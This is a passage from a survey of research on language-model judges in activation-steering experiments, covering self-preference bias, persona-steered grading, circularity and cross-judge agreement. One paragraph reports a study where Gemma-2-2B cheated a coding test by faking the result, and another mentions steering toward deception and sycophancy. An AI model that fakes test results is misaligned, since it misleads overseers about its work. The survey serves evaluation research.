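| Prompting | none; a language model writes a prompt from the concept name | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | trained to reproduce the examples with the concept | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering vector | trained to detect the concept and reproduce those examples | 0.543 |
| Subtracting averages | averages the activations over the examples | 0.239 |
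| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | none | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen using the examples | picks the feature that best separates them | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | trained to reproduce the examples with the concept | 0.026 |

The scores don't follow that pattern. The supervised steering vector was trained directly on GPT-4o-mini's text and scored lowest. The two sparse-autoencoder rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same kind of vector and differ only in how the researchers chose it. Choosing it with GPT-4o-mini's examples didn't raise the score.

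Prompting ranked first without using the examples, so circularity is unlikely to have produced the whole ranking. But GPT-4o-mini probably wrote the prompts too, since the appendix names no other model for the experiments. Circularity could still explain part of a particular gap, such as ReFT-r1's lead over the subtraction vectors.

### Strong models still favour their own answers

Larger models also prefer their own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two from each of four families, on 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from 1 (best) to 8. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

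A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

answer rank bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight values were positive, and the average was 1.22 places.

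| Family | Higher-tier model | Bias | Mid-tier model | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |

In three of the four families, the higher-tier model shows more bias. Google's models are the exception, but Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a later release than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the eight judges together preferred Flash's answers. Claude Opus 5's bias is close to its maximum of about 1. Its answers were the best in the group, with an average rank of about 2.0 from the other judges, and it nearly always ranked them first. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias could be larger because the other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 4.7, while it gave them 1.7. Eight models are too few to show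 that bias grows with capability, but there is no sign that it shrinks.

A blinded review by physicians is still incomplete, so in any single case the judge could be right about its own answer and the other seven wrong. But the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers. The true ranks of eight answers average 4.5, while the ranks the models gave their own answers average about 3.4. As a group, the models therefore overrate their own answers by about one place, whatever the physicians find.

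Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent the bias, which appeared in the main experiment even though the names were hidden. Showing them for 200 of the questions reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric for 100 questions left it almost unchanged at 1.26. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to features such as style, formatting or reasoning conventions. Shared beliefs could have the same effect, since a model that believes a treatment works will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging.

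The evidence is weaker when the judge is a different model from the same family. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each model judging itself. It therefore can't show whether Claude Opus 5, for example, favours Claude Sonnet 5's answers.

The effect also looks different on a rating scale, which most steering studies use. On a scale from 0 to 5, models scored their own answers between 0.75 points lower and 0.67 points higher than the other judges did on average. GPT-5.6 Terra scored itself lowest relative to the other judges, yet it ranked its own answers above 94% of their competitors. A judge that is strict with everyone can score its own text low and still favour it in a comparison.

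None of these answers came from steered models, so applying the results to steering takes some inference. Steered and unsteered replies usually come from the same model. If that model also grades them, any preference for its own text should raise both scores by similar amounts. But steering pushes replies away from the model's usual style, so the unsteered replies may benefit more, which would make steering look worse than it is. In AxBench, steering may have moved replies towards the judge's style, making the gain look larger. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether steering moves replies towards or away from the judge's style.

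### Grading with the steering left on

A model that grades its own outputs may still have the steering vector active. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) measured how much this can change the grades. They made steering vectors for seven pairs of opposite traits, including evil and good, and optimistic and pessimistic. Three open models graded 4,500 short answers to school questions, once without steering and once with each of the 14 traits. Language models had generated the answers, many of them under steering. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

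Models steered towards good or optimistic graded more leniently, and those steered towards evil or impolite graded more harshly. The largest change was in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, where steering towards good raised the average grade it gave the same answers by 0.233, from 0.525 to about 0.76. The average grades from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B changed by at most about 0.03 in either direction.

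Suppose a researcher tests whether steering towards good improves a model's answers by having the steered model grade the steered answers and the unsteered model grade the unsteered ones. The whole 0.233 shift would then appear as improvement. If the steered model graded both sets, most of the shift would cancel, because it was about the same for every kind of simulated student in Wu and Henriksson's study. Turning the vector off before grading removes this error and takes no extra compute, though the model is still grading itself.

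The largest average shifts were similar in the Qwen models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, although fewer shifts were statistically significant in the larger model (4 of 14, compared with 9 of 14). The contrast with gpt-oss-20b is harder to interpret. The researchers used the same steering strength in every model without rescaling the vectors, so they may simply have steered gpt-oss-20b more strongly than the Qwen models.

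The averages also hide large differences between questions. The gap between Qwen3-4B's most lenient and harshest personas was 0.338 on an essay question about censorship, but only 0.021 on a question about how substances cross cell membranes. Many steering rubrics, such as one for the persona of a caring peer, leave as much room for interpretation as the essay did. The study measured these shifts against the unsteered model, not against human graders, so it doesn't show which persona graded most accurately.

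### The argument that no better model can help

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this kind of circularity is structural and that a better model can't remove it. The paper concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. In one example, an agent running on GPT-5-mini calls a "risk expert" tool, which is just another language model, GPT-5.2, to assess a task. If the tool returns "high risk", the agent's software records that reply in the same way as a reading from a database, although nobody has checked anything in the world.

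The argument depends on a definition of warrant, meaning whatever justifies accepting a claim P:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that support the claim, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in new observations or new rules whose correctness someone has established independently. Romanchuk and Bondar then make three assumptions about the software:

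1. It treats the outputs of the agent and its tools as claims of the same type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool.
3. It lets claims generated by a language model influence which claims it accepts.

Under the paper's assumptions, the agent makes a claim, a second language model comments on it, and the software counts the comment as an observation supporting the claim. This is circular because the comment is itself a generated claim. The process remains circular with a stronger second model, which still produces claims rather than observations. The paper concludes that grading by language models is unsound for the same reason, unless the system keeps generated claims separate from observations. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

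Part of this applies to steering. Suppose GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples and judged the outputs, and a researcher replaces it in both roles with a much stronger model. The new judge may read more accurately, but its scores still depend on its own interpretation of the concept.

However, this conclusion is too strong for grading text. The risk of a task depends on facts that the second model never sees, but a judge of steered output can check the text itself for emojis, contradictions or loops. A more capable judge can therefore help by using evidence that a weaker one missed.

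The argument also can't explain why some language-model judges are worse than others. It applies equally to a judge that wrote the training examples and one that had no part in the pipeline, since both only generate claims. Yet Umbrela's agreement with people fell from 0.84 to 0.63 when its grades entered the systems, though the judge had not changed. The paper's remedy is to label generated claims as weak and keep them out of the set of observations. For steering research, this would mean treating a judge's scores as estimates and checking a sample against human labels, which count as new observations under the paper's definition.

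### Crossing capability with independence

The judge's error in a steering comparison can be split in two:

measured gain = true gain + error from misreading + error from dependence

As before, each error term counts only the difference between steered and unsteered text. A more capable judge should reduce the misreading term, but reducing the dependence term requires a judge that had no part in producing the output. Separating the two terms is a simplification, since a judge's misreading of a concept can also be built into the steering vector, but it shows what each kind of judge can establish.

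| Judge | Example | What its scores can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and dependent | a small model that also wrote the examples | little when they are high; low scores count against a method that the dependence should have helped |
| Strong and dependent | a leading model that also wrote the examples | whether the text is readable and fits that model's idea of the concept, but not whether other readers share the idea |
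| Weak and independent | a small model from another family with no role in the pipeline | large differences between methods, if its errors fall equally on them |
| Strong and independent | a leading model from another family with no role in the pipeline | smaller differences between methods; success rates still need checking against human labels |

Even a strong, independent judge may share errors with the models that built the pipeline, since unrelated models are trained on much of the same text. But its errors are less likely to favour one method just because that method used the judge's examples.

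The closest thing to a practical test of independence comes from *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of grading long reports. Its pipeline generates "nuggets" from source documents. These are question-and-answer pairs covering the facts that a good report should contain, and a report's score is the share of them it answers correctly. *DoGMaTiQ* used the nuggets to rank 59 systems that write reports from news articles in several languages. Ten of those systems used Crucible, a tool that generates its own nuggets with a Llama model (Meta's open family) and uses them to write the report.

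When a Llama model also wrote the nuggets for grading, the Crucible systems were outliers with highly inflated scores, and the resulting ranking correlated only weakly (τ = 0.32) with the ranking based on human-written nuggets. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the nuggets, the outliers disappeared and τ rose to 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of a different model family and nuggets grounded in source documents.

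Grounding alone can't have been enough, because the Llama nuggets came from the same kind of documents and the researchers found them factually sound. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because switching to Claude changed both the nugget writer's model family and its quality. The researchers expect Crucible systems running on Claude to produce a similar cluster of outliers under Claude's nuggets, which would point to dependence, but they didn't test this. The main pipeline wasn't fully independent of Llama either, because a Llama model chose the wording of merged questions and removed implausible answers.

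The advantage is also smaller against a stricter reference. In both of those comparisons, the same automatic grader decided whether each report answered each nugget, including the nuggets written by people. When people made those decisions too, the Claude and Llama versions tied at a τ of 0.505. Claude's version was barely ahead on Spearman's ρ (0.664 to 0.653) and clearly ahead only on a form of τ that weights the top systems more heavily (0.383 to 0.287). The inflated Crucible scores are therefore firmer evidence of circularity than the gap between 0.32 and 0.73.

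Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test, though some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping text. They consider it more robust to take a majority vote among several judges and exclude any judge related to the system being scored. In steering research, "related" has to cover more than a shared maker. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna was related to Castillo and colleagues' Mancelle-3B because it had helped select the model's features, and an independent score would have needed a judge from another family.

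## Do conclusions change when the judge is replaced?

Researchers can test how much a result depends on the judge by having a second model score the same steered texts. Several steering papers from 2026 do this, and in most of them the judges give different scores but rank the methods in nearly the same order. In one small project, however, three of the results changed with the judge.

Some of the tests use a judge of similar capability from another model family, and only one replaces a cheap judge with a clearly stronger model.

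### Three judges on 88,000 texts

The largest test comes from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, in which Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to find a good layer and strength for a steering vector. They steered Gemma-3-27B towards 20 concepts, including humour, hedging and a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept they generated 100 replies at each of 39 combinations of layer and strength, plus 500 replies by prompting for the concept without steering.

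The usual judge was Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller than the steered model and from the same family. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite then scored the same 88,000 replies. All three judges rated concept and coherence from 0 to 100.

The judges differed widely in leniency, with average concept scores of 59.2 from Gemma-3-12B, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Nova 2 Lite. But they largely agreed on which settings worked better. The table gives the ordinary correlation first and the rank correlation second. The first two columns compare average scores across all 800 settings, including the prompted ones. The last column compares the best combined score that steering reached for each of the 20 concepts.

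| Judges compared | Concept score | Coherence | Best score per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-3-12B | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.72 |
| Nova 2 Lite and Gemma-3-12B | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.68 |

The rank correlations for coherence look worse than they are. Many settings tied at between 90 and 100, where the exact order means little.

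On concept scores, the two outside judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite, agree more with each other than either does with Gemma-3-12B, which was the most lenient. A bias toward text from its own model family would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary inaccuracy in a fairly small judge. GPT-4.1 mini isn't fully independent either, because GPT-5, another OpenAI model, wrote the contrasting prompts used to build the steering vectors. Nova 2 Lite, which has no such connection, was the strictest, though with only three judges that could be a coincidence.

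The judges agreed less about which setting was best. All three picked the same layer and strength for 9 of the 20 concepts, two of the three agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. This is far better than chance, since three judges picking at random from 39 settings would all agree about once in 1,500 times. Still, for the other 11 concepts, a researcher's choice of setting could depend on the judge.

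Some of this disagreement may come from the formula for the combined score. Robertson and colleagues average concept and coherence in their main analysis, but in the cross-judge test they multiply them and divide by 100. Suppose a lenient judge gives one steering setting 60 for concept and 95 for coherence, and a stronger setting 80 and 70. The combined scores are 57 and 56, so this judge picks the first setting. A second judge gives the same coherence scores but 15 points less for concept everywhere, so its combined scores are 42.75 and 45.5, and it picks the second setting. If both judges averaged the scores, both would pick the first. A constant difference in leniency can therefore change the chosen setting when the scores are multiplied, but not when they are averaged.

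Robertson and colleagues point out that the judges' best scores rise and fall together across concepts, even where those scores come from different settings. But each best score comes from the setting that judge scored highest, so these correlations don't show how far GPT-4.1 mini's score would drop at the setting Gemma-3-12B scored highest. That drop is what matters if one judge is used to tune the steering and another to evaluate it.

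### A stronger judge for ORBIT

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) replaced a cheap judge with a much stronger one. Their method steers a model towards several traits at once by rotating its activations instead of adding a vector. They compared it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between average activations, and with K-Steering, which uses a trained classifier. The cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply from 0 to 10 on every target trait and from 0 to 100 on coherence.

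The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-score the whole evaluation for one of their three models, Qwen2.5-7B, on one of their two main benchmarks. The traits were deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.775 for the target traits and 0.860 for coherence.

When the researchers steered towards two or three traits at once, both judges ranked ORBIT first, CAA second, K-Steering third and the unsteered model last. With a single trait, ORBIT and CAA swapped places.

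The size of the gap between the two methods explains the difference. In a separate test with pairs of traits on the same model, GPT-4o-mini gave ORBIT an average target score of 3.51 at its standard setting and gave CAA no more than 2.16 at any of the six strengths tested. Claude's scores would have to shift that gap by more than 1.3 points in CAA's favour to reverse the ranking. With one trait, the two methods' scores were close, so a much smaller difference between the judges was enough to reverse it.

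This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini's ranking of clearly different methods can stay the same when a more capable judge replaces it. But the test covers only one model and one set of traits. Claude also comes from a different model family than GPT-4o-mini, so the test can't separate the effects of capability and independence.

GPT-4o-mini also influenced the texts that Claude scored. For CAA and K-Steering, the researchers searched for the greatest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the output coherent. A stricter judge might have led to lower strengths and therefore different texts. Re-scoring saved outputs can't detect this kind of error. To test for it, the researchers would also have to repeat the search with the second judge.

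### Leniency that differs between methods

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compared three cheap judges from different companies: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each scored outputs from several steering methods on AxBench's task and on an open-ended writing task. One judge was consistently more lenient and another stricter, but the ranking of the methods was stable across judges on both tasks.

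The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two judges. It also reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) in a form that ignores constant differences in leniency between judges. The table shows both for five of the seven methods, tested on Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.85 |
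| Subtracting averages | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| PCA, a steering vector along the main direction of variation | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DPO, training on pairs of better and worse replies | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| All seven methods pooled | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The pooled alpha of 0.81 is higher than the alpha for every individual method except LoRA. Pooling makes agreement easier because some methods hardly work and others work well, and any reasonable judge can tell those apart. Agreement within a method is a harder test, since the judges have to agree on which of its replies succeeded.

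For prompting and DPO, the ICC is well above alpha, so much of the judges' disagreement there is about how high to score. Jafari and colleagues also mention these two methods as examples of one judge being more lenient. For subtracting averages, the two measures are the same. The difference in leniency therefore seems to vary with the method, and a difference that varies doesn't cancel when researchers compare methods. It was too small to change the order here, but it could change the order of methods with similar scores.

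The low alpha for DPO matters because MetaSteer is trained with DPO, so the judges agreed least on the outputs closest to the paper's own method. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO outputs may express the concept more subtly. Alpha also falls when most replies deserve similar scores, so the judges' errors may have been no larger on these texts than on others.

The three judges are in the same price tier, so the test provides little evidence about whether a more capable judge would rank the methods differently. It does help show whether GPT-4o-mini's ranking came from its part in creating AxBench's examples. If it did, Gemini and Claude would be less likely to reproduce that ranking.

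### A project whose results changed

The strongest contrary case is STOHLE, a project described in a forum post by jannallenberger. It steered small models towards chosen topics and tested whether generating several drafts, or recycling rejected ones, improved the result. The first judge, a cheap language model from the same family as the steered model, scored each text from 0 to 100.

The replacement was a natural-language-inference model, a type of model trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. It scored how strongly a text was about the target topic compared with competing topics. The author also set a writing-quality requirement so that gibberish about the right topic couldn't win. Three results changed:

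- Generating many drafts and keeping the best had beaten generating one by 15.6 points. With the new judge, the gain vanished.
- A method for reading from the activations how on-topic a draft was had seemed to work only in larger models. With the new judge it worked in the smallest one too.
- Recycling rejected drafts had seemed to do significant harm. With the new judge it had no effect.

Only the first result clearly supports the claim that the small judge always scored methods more favorably than its replacement. In the other two, the small judge made a method look worse. It therefore seems to have either added errors in both directions or measured something different.

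Replacing the judge did not change the basic finding that steering works. On topics held out for the final test, steering raised the new judge's topic-adherence score by 0.42 (p < 0.001). The results that did change concerned refinements to steering.

One author ran the project, with Claude Opus 4.8 doing the implementation and analysis. The forum's moderators rejected the post, saying it didn't explain why the work mattered. The author fixed the analysis plan before using the test set. But nobody compared either judge with human labels, and the author says the disagreement doesn't show which judge was right.

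It's also unclear which change caused the reversals. The new judge came from outside the steered model's family, compared topics instead of giving an absolute score, and was paired with a separate quality requirement. It wasn't necessarily more capable, because the project ran on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, too little for a frontier model as either the judge or the steered model. STOHLE is evidence that a result can depend on how the judge works, but it doesn't test whether a stronger language model would have avoided the problem.

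Two strong judges can also disagree about individual texts. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, another forum post, gave Gemma-2-2B a coding test that it could pass only by faking the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled whether each reply cheated, and their kappa on a sample of 100 replies was only 0.44. When Sonnet labelled replies twice with different calibration examples, the kappa between its two sets of labels was 0.35.

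The post's main negative result mostly held with both judges. Removing a direction that predicted cheating from the model's activations didn't consistently reduce cheating. The average change was about zero with Sonnet as the judge and a fall of 9 percentage points with Opus, but most of that fall came from one of the six comparisons. The author stands by the negative result but is less confident in the absolute cheating rates. The evidence is weak because each condition had 30 to 50 replies and the forum's automatic filter rejected the post as written by a language model. Still, it shows that two leading models don't always give consistent labels.

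### Why large gaps survive and small ones may not

These results are compatible. As with the measured gain, replacing the judge affects the comparison only if it changes the two methods' scores by different amounts. Their order reverses only if this difference favours the losing method by more than the gap under the old judge.

The same reasoning explains why judges can agree across all settings and still choose different best settings. Suppose two judges make unrelated errors of about the same size. Let T be the variance of the grades that careful humans would give (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread), and let E be the variance of each judge's errors. Then:

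correlation between the judges = T / (T + E)

Suppose two judges make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across settings that range from no effect to broken text, the true grades might have a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between the two judges' grades is then 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Among the few best settings, the true grades might have a standard deviation of only 5, which lowers the correlation to 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. The correlation falls, even though the judges are as accurate as before, because the true grades now vary less than the judges' errors.

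A high correlation over a wide range of strengths is therefore weak evidence for a claim about two similar settings. Robertson and colleagues tested only every fifth layer and three strengths. On a finer grid, neighbouring settings would be more alike, so the judges would probably agree less often on which is best. Each average in that study also covers at least 100 replies, which cancels out many random errors, so the judges are likely to agree less on single replies.

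Some measures magnify small disagreements between judges. ORBIT's "geometric gain" combines the improvements on several traits and is positive only if every trait improves. Suppose one judge finds improvements of 2 points on empathy and 0.1 on humour, on a ten-point scale. The gain is the geometric mean, √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. If another judge agrees on empathy but scores the change in humour 0.2 points lower, at −0.1, the gain is about −0.45, and the result counts as a failure instead of a success.

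Replacing the judge can also change absolute success rates, because even a uniform difference in leniency doesn't cancel out in them. Gemma-3-12B's and Nova 2 Lite's average concept scores differ by 19 points, so if a score of 50 or above counts as success, the two judges could give very different success rates for the same replies.

Replacing the judge can change the size of the difference between two replies' scores even when their order stays the same. Jafari and colleagues print two replies to a question about clothes drawers, both meant to use scientific terms, with scores from GPT-4o-mini and from a person. GPT-4o-mini gave the prompted reply 1 on each of AxBench's three rubrics and the DPO reply 2 on each, so their overall scores were 1 and 2. The person rated the prompted reply higher for fluency and the DPO reply lower for relevance than GPT-4o-mini did. AxBench's formula turns the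 person's ratings into overall scores of 1.2 and 1.5. The DPO reply scores higher with both graders, but its lead is 1.0 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.3 with the person.

One pair of texts can't show how often this happens. The wider check in the same paper covers 50 outputs, which one postgraduate student and GPT-4o-mini scored with the same instructions. Their scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.70. The check has no human reference scores for the other two judges, so it doesn't show whether the lenient or the strict one was closer to human opinion.

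### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

The formula above assumes that the judges make unrelated errors. In practice they often learn from similar text and follow the same rubric, so they may make the same mistakes. Let S be the variance of the errors that two judges share, and E the variance of the errors that each makes separately. If the three parts are unrelated to one another:

correlation between the judges = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

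correlation of either judge with careful humans = √(T / (T + S + E))

Suppose 90% of the variance in each judge's scores comes from the quality that careful humans measure, and 10% from errors specific to that judge. The judges' scores then correlate at 0.9 with each other and about 0.95 with the humans' scores. If instead 40% comes from quality, 50% from errors the judges share and 10% from errors specific to each judge, the judges' scores still correlate at 0.9 with each other but at only about 0.63 with the humans'. Agreement between the judges therefore can't show which case applies.

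Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give the same text different scores on the same scale, at least one must be misreading the rubric, unless the rubric allows both readings. Replacing the judge is therefore a good way to find problems, but agreement between judges is weak evidence that there are none.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* compared Gemma and Qwen judges of similar size on 34,840 scores covering four of the study's six types of prompt. The judges' scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.89 and a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the paper's main negative findings, that the similarity between two steering directions explains little of the variation in side effects, also held up with both judges. On Gemma-3-4B, similarity explained about 6% of the variation with the main judge, and 3.5% when the researchers used both judges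 on a smaller set of steered behaviours.

The comparison with a person was much less reassuring. One author rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across behaviours. Only four behaviours met the paper's standard of 0.70: detecting harmful intent (1.00), empathy (0.99), simplicity for novices (0.87) and use of analogies (0.81).

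The 0.93 and the 0.30 aren't directly comparable, because the first pools scores from different kinds of prompt, which makes agreement easier, and the second covers one behaviour at a time. With only 20 replies, a measured correlation of 0.30 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to almost 0.7. The human ratings may also be wrong, or influenced by the language model that drafted them for the author to correct. Still, the close agreement between the two judges might suggest that their scores are accurate, and the check failed to confirm this for 11 of the 15 behaviours.

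Judges that share only a rubric can still make the same errors. Ghasemi and colleagues print a reply from Llama-3.2-3B, steered to sound cautious while giving advice on sustainable living. The reply uses the phrase "be mindful" eight times, and one item of advice begins by repeating its own heading. GPT-4o-mini gave it 8 out of 10 for caution, compared with 3 for the unsteered reply, and gave both replies 95 out of 100 for coherence.

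A stronger judge that followed the paper's instructions faithfully could also give the steered reply a high score, because the instructions define coherence by grammar, consistency and whether the text answers the question, and don't mention repetition. A careful reader might still find the reply repetitive and only superficially cautious. In that case, the two judges would agree without measuring what the reader cares about.

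None of these studies grades the same steered outputs with a small judge, a frontier judge and human readers. Ghasemi and colleagues compare a cheap judge with a much stronger one but have no human scores. Jafari and colleagues and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* each include one human rater, but the judges they compare are similar in size or price. These studies can therefore show that a stronger judge gives different scores, but not how often its scores are closer to those of careful human graders.

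## Which errors do stronger judges keep or add?

A stronger judge misreads fewer texts, but it may grade more generously than the experts it replaces, share false beliefs with the model it grades, or apply its own rule instead of the researcher's. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from ordinary model output, so it applies to steered text only by inference.

### High on one benchmark, low on another

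Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from Qwen 3 8B to the frontier models of spring 2026. The judges made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench labels mark which of two answers people preferred, JudgeBench labels mark which is objectively correct, and RewardBench mixes many kinds of better and worse answers. The table gives six judges' kappa with the benchmark labels and their rank among the 21.

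| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 (19) | 0.325 (17) | 0.622 (20) |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench (the abstract gives 14), while MiniMax M2.7 ranks 12 places higher. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stay in the top four throughout. MT-Bench ranks mean little in the middle of the list, because all 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 and adjacent judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. JudgeBench scores are more spread out, from 0.271 to 0.875.

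GPT-4o-mini, the AxBench judge, is near the bottom on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa is 0.55 higher on JudgeBench but only 0.09 higher on MT-Bench, so greater capability helps much more when there is a right answer than when the judge has to match people's preferences. People also disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can do on MT-Bench. Checking whether a steered reply names a particular temperature is more like JudgeBench, while rating how well it adopts the persona of a caring peer is more like MT-Bench. A researcher should give most weight to the benchmark closest to the rubric, though this only narrows the choice of judge because none of the three was designed to test over-steered text.

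The paper reports 85% agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of about 0.48, and the researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. By their own formula, though, that much chance agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa seems to include.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it chose the output in one of the two positions in about 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of this bias.

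Newer models can still show position bias. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 favoured one position by 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict slightly more often when the order was swapped, but its changes were split more evenly between the two positions. On the harder JudgeBench questions, GPT-4o-mini changed 38% of its verdicts after a swap, while GPT-5.4 changed only 11%. The researchers had turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so these figures may understate its ability.

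Even strong judges have difficulty with close comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. In the harder version, all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is similar to comparing several outputs from one steered model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. People also gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

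### Leniency in frontier models

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared five frontier judges with experts who are native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The experts wrote 103 questions and used weighted checklists to grade 302 answers from three models. Correct points add to an answer's score, errors subtract from it, and the total is expressed as a percentage of the maximum. The experts gave the answers an average score of 36%.

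Four of the five judges gave higher scores than the experts on average. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, split each judge's average error into the part from scoring higher than the experts and the part from scoring lower.

| Judge | Average difference from experts | Points too high | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
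| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +6.6 | 9.5 | 2.9 |

None of these judges is off by the same amount on every answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scores answers 6.1 points too high on average, but it scores some too low. Grok 4.3 has a small average difference because its large errors in both directions nearly cancel.

The checklists probably account for some of the leniency. Experts added an error to an answer's checklist only after finding it in that answer. A judge that disagreed about one of these errors could only raise the score, and the checklist gave judges no way to penalize errors the expert had missed. Each answer also had only one expert grader, and the Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi ones. The study shows that frontier judges can be lenient, but 6 points is not a general estimate of how lenient they are.

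*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had models write military planning briefs for ten invented crises, then graded them against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, with GPT-5.6 as the main judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 graded the same briefs using the same prompt, and both were more lenient than GPT-5.6 by a roughly constant amount. On a shared set of 216 briefs by ten models, the rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.89 to 0.94. Models ranked next to each other often had overlapping uncertainty ranges, so these correlations are mainly evidence that the judges agreed about the larger differences between models.

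Four trained planners graded a sample of the same kind of item, and 164 items had a majority verdict. On these, the main judge, GPT-5.6, was harsher than the planners overall, and the difference came from the items that described a mistake. GPT-5.6 marked the mistake as present in about 45% of those 42 items, and the planners did so in 17%. On the other 122 items, which described something a brief should contain, GPT-5.6 marked about 58% as failed and the planners about 60%.

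Some of that harshness may come from the format. A "pass" on a mistake item meant the mistake was present, which confused graders. The researchers later corrected 13 such items worded the other way round. GPT-5.6 also listed only the items that failed, and the software counted the rest as passes, so if the judge overlooked an item, the brief could get credit for missing content or a penalty for a mistake it hadn't made.

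The OpenAI judge was stricter than the Google and Anthropic judges in both studies, which may reflect a real difference between the companies' models. But whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than people also depends on how the rubric counts omissions, so a steering researcher can't assume that GPT-5.4 will be strict, or Claude lenient, under a different rubric.

### Two companies, one mistake

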